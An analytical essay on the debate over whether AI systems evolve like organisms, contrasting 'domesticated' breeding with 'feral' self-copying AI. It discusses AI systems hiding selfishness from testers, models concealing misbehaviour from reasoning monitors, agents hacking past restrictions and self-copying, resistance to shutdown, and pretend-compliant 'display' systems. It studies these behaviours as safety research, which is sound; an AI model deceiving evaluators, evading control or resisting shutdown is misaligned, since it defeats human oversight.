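Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding does too. They use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea that a process can be more or less Darwinian. In typical biological evolution, offspring inherit from one or two parents, most changes are small, and nobody directs the process. AI companies copy features from rivals, replace whole designs at once and decide which systems to keep. Boudry and Friederich consider this last difference the most important.

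Critics accuse Hendrycks of changing the meaning of "natural selection" partway through his argument. To show that it applies to AI, he uses a broad definition that includes breeding, but his evidence that it produces selfish creatures comes from the wild, where nobody chooses which ones reproduce.

By their definition, a population is domesticated if humans control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates. AI systems so far are fully domesticated, because GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and copying itself. Domesticated populations can still be dangerous, since some breeders have produced fighting dogs and an army could breed AI systems to kill. The argument therefore gives reason to expect docility only if breeders want it and can select for it.

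Boudry and Friederich think people can often control which traits are selected in AI systems, even in a competitive market. Flying became safer while airlines competed, because passengers cared about safety and regulators enforced it. AI is harder to regulate than aircraft because it has so many uses and its inner workings are hard to understand. But farmers bred crops for centuries without knowing about genes, so people can select for traits without understanding the mechanism behind them.

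This is a good answer to the claim that obscurity makes selection blind. It is less reassuring about safety, since Boudry and Friederich mention potato varieties that unexpectedly turned poisonous, and an AI system, unlike a potato, could behave differently when tested. They agree that a selfish AI that understood its situation would try to hide its selfishness from its breeders. They reply that it would have to become selfish first, and that a Darwinian account needs selfishness to build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it.

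But an AI system can acquire a dangerous aim without generations of selection. Anthropic's reward-seeking model acquired its aim during training and showed few signs of a problem in ordinary behaviour tests. Boudry and Friederich set such cases aside because they aren't Darwinian. That is fair in a reply to Hendrycks, but it means their argument covers only one route to control-seeking AI.

Boudry and Friederich also concede that they would expect much the same outcome as Hendrycks if AI systems copied themselves without human supervision and competed for computing time and money. Such systems might seek dominance and aggressively resist being switched off. Boudry and Friederich call this "going feral", the term for domesticated animals that escape and breed on their own. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of such escapes in biology, notes that domestication can leave organisms less able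 to thrive in the wild, yet many animals and plants have gone feral.

Boudry and Friederich add that highly intelligent systems might plan their own evolution after escaping, so selection would still not be blind. But the AI systems themselves would then be the breeders, and the argument from domestication does not show which traits they would want.

### Two scenarios and the Darwin Gödel Machine

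In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels joined the dispute with *Evolvable AI*, a paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. *Evolvable AI* distinguishes two scenarios. In a "breeder" scenario, humans decide what counts as success and control reproduction. In an "ecosystem" scenario, selection arises from an open environment, and human control erodes. These correspond closely to domestication and going feral. Both sides of the dispute agree that the ecosystem scenario is more dangerous, but they disagree about how close it is and how safe breeding would be.

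The Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 system in which coding agents rewrite their own code, is a useful test of the distinction. It works in a loop:

1. It picks an agent from an archive of earlier ones.
2. A language model writes a modified version of that agent.
3. The new version takes tests of programming ability. One, SWE-bench, consists of bugs to fix, and another, Polyglot, is a set of coding challenges.
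4. Successful versions stay in the archive and can become parents themselves.

Since the agents are programmers, a better agent may also be better at improving its successors. According to Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Müller and colleagues see this as one of the techniques "edging closer" to an ecosystem. Boudry disagrees, because people chose the tests that largely determine which agents have offspring. The comparison with Tierra, Ray's world of self-copying programs, favours Boudry:

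| | Tierra | Darwin Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Source of new variants | Random errors | A language model's changes to the code |
| What decides which variants leave copies | Competition for memory and processor time | Mainly scores on tests that people chose |
| What does the copying | The programs themselves | The surrounding system, which people built |

The Darwin Gödel Machine fits the breeder scenario. Its agents write the new variants, but people still choose the tests and control where copies run. To become an ecosystem, it would need agents that could spread whether or not they did well on the tests, for example by copying themselves to other computers.

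Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators need something more measurable than two scenarios. They propose checking for five properties: creating new instances without human help, passing on changes, producing variation, facing selection, and having access to outside tools or resources. Their list counts benchmarks as a source of selection, so the Darwin Gödel Machine would count as having an evolutionary loop even though humans decide how it is scored. This approach seems sensible, because if a system bred by humans already has the other four properties, one careless change in access may be enough for them to lose control of its selection.

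A human-chosen score can also measure the wrong thing. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models agents that generate variants of themselves, evaluate them and keep the best. If the evaluation has the wrong target, generating more variants makes the agents converge faster on the wrong behaviour, while their measured performance keeps improving. In the model, natural selection acting on real outcomes can eventually correct the mistake, though perhaps slowly. Deliberate selection with a bad score can therefore lead to lower long-run growth in the model than no deliberate selection.

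### Many breeders, and breeders with other aims

Müller and colleagues object that Boudry and Friederich assume central control. Anyone can download and modify an open-weight model, whose developer has published the numbers that make up its neural network. Users, hobbyists and competitors then influence which versions spread, and Müller and colleagues think this "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology".

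Boudry answers that domestication usually worked this way, as when thousands of medieval farmers produced crop varieties without any central programme. He adds that people with different preferences should shape AI in different ways, as they did with dogs, which makes it less likely that all AI will come to seek dominance.

Diversity among breeders can cancel out selection for traits on which their preferences differ, but not for traits that could help a system spread whatever its users want. One person may want help with homework and another a companion, but a system that persuades its users not to delete it ends up with more copies in both cases.

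The next objection is that selection continues after release. A company may select for docility, but platforms may then favour versions that hold users' attention, and criminals may favour those that evade filters. Boudry replies that platforms and criminals are still breeders, with bad intentions. Their selection is deliberate, as it was when tobacco companies designed cigarettes to be addictive, so blind evolution isn't needed to explain the result.

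His reply explains who is responsible, but it doesn't make the resulting systems easier to control. Suppose a spammer releases a hundred variants every day and keeps whichever gets past the most filters. After a year, the spammer may have a system that is very good at evading control, even though a human bred every generation. But the spammer selected for evasion, so the result wouldn't show that control-seeking emerges unbidden.

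### Chess computers and cognitive capacity

The most important objection is that AI developers select for something that could weaken their own control. Farmers bred cattle for traits such as milk yield, which don't help a cow escape, whereas the cognitive capacity that developers select for might help an AI system do so. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, reproduces a figure that contrasts the two cases and shows control over AI eroding as benchmark scores rise.

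In the calculation about awkward systems, this would mean a falling detection rate. Developers who catch 30 per cent of such systems keep them rare. If more capable systems hide the trait better and the rate drops to 10 per cent, selection favours the trait again, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

Boudry offers chess computers as a counterexample. People have selected them for ability for decades, and they now play far better than the best humans, yet they are no harder to control. He concludes that a desire for dominance or self-preservation has to come from direct programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection, and that cognitive capacity alone doesn't produce it.

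Chess shows that ability at a task can increase enormously without any loss of human control. It also weakens Hendrycks's AlphaZero example, since AlphaZero is harder to understand than Deep Blue but just as easy to switch off. However, Boudry's own paper with Friederich gives a reason to doubt that the same holds for other AI systems. They write that a chess program has no conception of what it is or how it interacts with the world. They also report a widespread expectation that developers will have strong incentives to build systems with such awareness, because those systems will be more powerful.

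A chess program can only make chess moves, but developers of general-purpose agents select for skill at using computers, understanding people and getting around obstacles. Any of these skills could also help an agent get around a restriction, as hacking skill did for the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

Boudry could reply that those agents had no desire to dominate, and the evidence suggests he would be right, but Müller and colleagues' objection doesn't depend on such a desire. Control also erodes if capable agents get around restrictions more often because it helps them finish their tasks. Researchers could run a fairer test than chess by giving successive versions of a general-purpose agent the same tools and restrictions, then measuring how often each version broke the restrictions when this helped with its task and when it didn't. If later versions broke them more often only when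 it helped, the result would support Müller and colleagues on control and Boudry on motives.

Müller and colleagues also point to signs of deception in current language models. Boudry attributes most of these to the models' ability to continue stories, and adds that developers train against deceptive behaviour. But such training can teach models to conceal the behaviour. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, cite a 2025 experiment that penalised models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models kept misbehaving but hid it.

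### The exchange in PNAS

Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) is a magazine version of Boudry's answers, which Boudry also condensed into a letter to PNAS. In the letter, Boudry agreed that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a serious threat but argued that Müller and colleagues had overstated how close the danger was.

In July, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) responded with *Reply to Boudry*, which appeals first to the precautionary principle, by which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to put off measures against serious or irreversible harm. It then argues that when the possible outcomes include the collapse of society, the only acceptable course is to plan for the worst that experts consider possible. Taken literally, this would make the probability of the threat, and so most of the dispute, irrelevant. The reply's title says the threat is too grave to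 leave to intuition, yet the text counts the "intuition" that Müller and his colleagues share with Hendrycks as a reason for alarm.

Their argument about testing is stronger. Breeders judge complex AI systems by their behaviour, and tests can miss rare disasters. For example, a system that fails catastrophically once in 100,000 tasks has a 99 per cent chance of passing a test of 1,000 tasks. Over its first million tasks in use, it would fail about ten times. Human control over copying doesn't solve this, because the breeder would approve the system in good faith.

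The reply also says that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit prompting and have exploited security flaws to make unauthorised copies. This is a change from April, when the PNAS paper said that known agents were not capable of full self-replication, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that the self-copying isn't a product of evolution, but they say it opens the way to the ecosystem scenario. For the copies to evolve, they would also have to differ in heritable ways that affect how well they spread.

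Müller and colleagues had warned of a "Wuhan moment" for AI. Boudry objected to the analogy because the COVID-19 virus came from a lineage that had evolved in wild animals for a very long time, whereas AI has always been domesticated. Müller and colleagues accept the difference but say they meant that people knew before the pandemic how new diseases could jump from animals to humans and could have regulated the risks more strictly.

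Boudry thinks some AI systems will probably go feral eventually, through accident or malice. But he expects an arms race more than a catastrophe, as with computer viruses, which security experts have contained for decades. He also expects well-behaved AI to help hunt down feral systems.

Computer viruses may be a poor comparison for a feral AI, which might write new variants of itself. Boudry and Friederich list most viruses as marginal cases of evolution because they copy themselves without producing new variants. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* describes Müller and colleagues' suggestion that a language model could work out which abilities it needs to survive, then find and incorporate the code. Bacteria similarly take up genes for antibiotic resistance from other species, without having to wait for the right mutation.

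### How well an imperfect breeder can do

Antibiotics illustrate another of Müller and colleagues' warnings, that imperfect control selects for whatever escapes it. Boudry accepts this for feral AI, but breeders are imperfect too. Lo and Zhao's model of coevolution includes a case in which people limit the copying of AI systems they judge to be self-serving. Four types of system compete:

- Self-directed systems use all their resources to copy themselves.
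- Compliant systems really do help people, which reduces their copying by a share $c$.
- Display systems only appear to help, which reduces their copying by $c_D$.
- Escape systems copy themselves where people can't interfere, which reduces it by $c_E$.

Evaluators misjudge compliant and self-directed systems with probability $\epsilon$, and a system they judge to be self-directed loses a share $\pi$ of its copies. Compliant systems therefore grow in proportion to

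$$(1-c)(1-\epsilon\pi),$$

while self-directed ones grow in proportion to $1-(1-\epsilon)\pi$. Display and escape systems avoid the penalty entirely. Lo and Zhao give an example in which $c$ and $\epsilon$ are both 0.1, $c_D$ is 0.15 and $c_E$ is 0.2:

| Penalty | Self-directed | Compliant | Display | Escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | **0.910** | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 0.3 | 0.730 | **0.873** | 0.850 | 0.800 |
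| 0.9 | 0.190 | 0.819 | **0.850** | 0.800 |

With a weak penalty, self-directed systems do best. A moderate penalty favours compliance, as Boudry would hope. A very strong one favours systems that only pretend to comply, because evaluators sometimes punish compliant systems by mistake, a risk that pretending systems never face. In this example, compliance does best only if the penalty is between about 0.12 and 0.56. If pretending took as little effort as complying, no penalty would make compliance the best strategy.

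Compliance may not last after people lose control of copying. If people no longer reward AI systems for helping, and being helpful reduces a system's copying by 5 per cent per generation, the ratio of fully compliant systems to self-directed ones would fall to about 8 per cent of its starting value after 50 generations. This would take one human generation if 50 AI generations pass in that time.

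In the same model, natural selection can also favour helpful AI systems, an outcome Hendrycks didn't consider likely. Copies of one system can all fail together, for instance when their shared infrastructure breaks down. If people mostly restore the systems that have helped them, helpfulness can be an advantage overall, even though it slows copying in normal times. That advantage shrinks as AI systems become able to restore themselves.

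Lo and Zhao describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts, since nobody has good estimates of numbers such as $c_D$. But the model does show that a breeder can fully control which systems get copied and still end up with a population of pretenders.

### What digital evolution can and can't settle

Müller and colleagues draw on decades of digital evolution experiments, including Tierra, to argue that selfish replication reliably leads to cheating and parasitism. Tierra's parasites evolved without a score or a breeder. Their evolution therefore supports the claim that unsupervised copying is dangerous, which Boudry already accepts, but doesn't show what would happen under a breeder.

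Results vary even when no breeder selects the agents. Some of Hamon and colleagues' simulated foragers evolved to leave some food uneaten. Hendrycks might call this selfish too, since that food probably fed their offspring. But in that case, we can't infer from a prediction that evolution will produce "selfish" AI whether the AI will seize resources or conserve them.

In some experiments, the researchers acted somewhat like breeders. How Floreano and colleagues chose parents affected whether unrelated robots evolved to mislead or help one another. But the robots were far too simple to know that anyone was selecting them, so the experiments don't show how well selective breeding would work on systems that understand the test.

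Cicala and colleagues came closest to comparing the two scenarios directly. Their programs solved more of the harder arithmetic tasks when the system copied them than when they had to copy themselves. Both setups rewarded arithmetic, so control over copying made a difference. The result lends a little support to the view, shared by both sides, that AI systems shouldn't control their own reproduction.

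Researchers could test the remaining disagreement by adding an imperfect breeder to Tierra, in the form of a routine that periodically removes the programs it detects as parasites. They would vary how many parasites the routine misses. If parasites died out once it caught enough of them, Boudry's confidence in domestication would gain support. If parasites that the routine couldn't detect replaced the old ones, Müller and colleagues' warning about antibiotics would apply to breeders as well.
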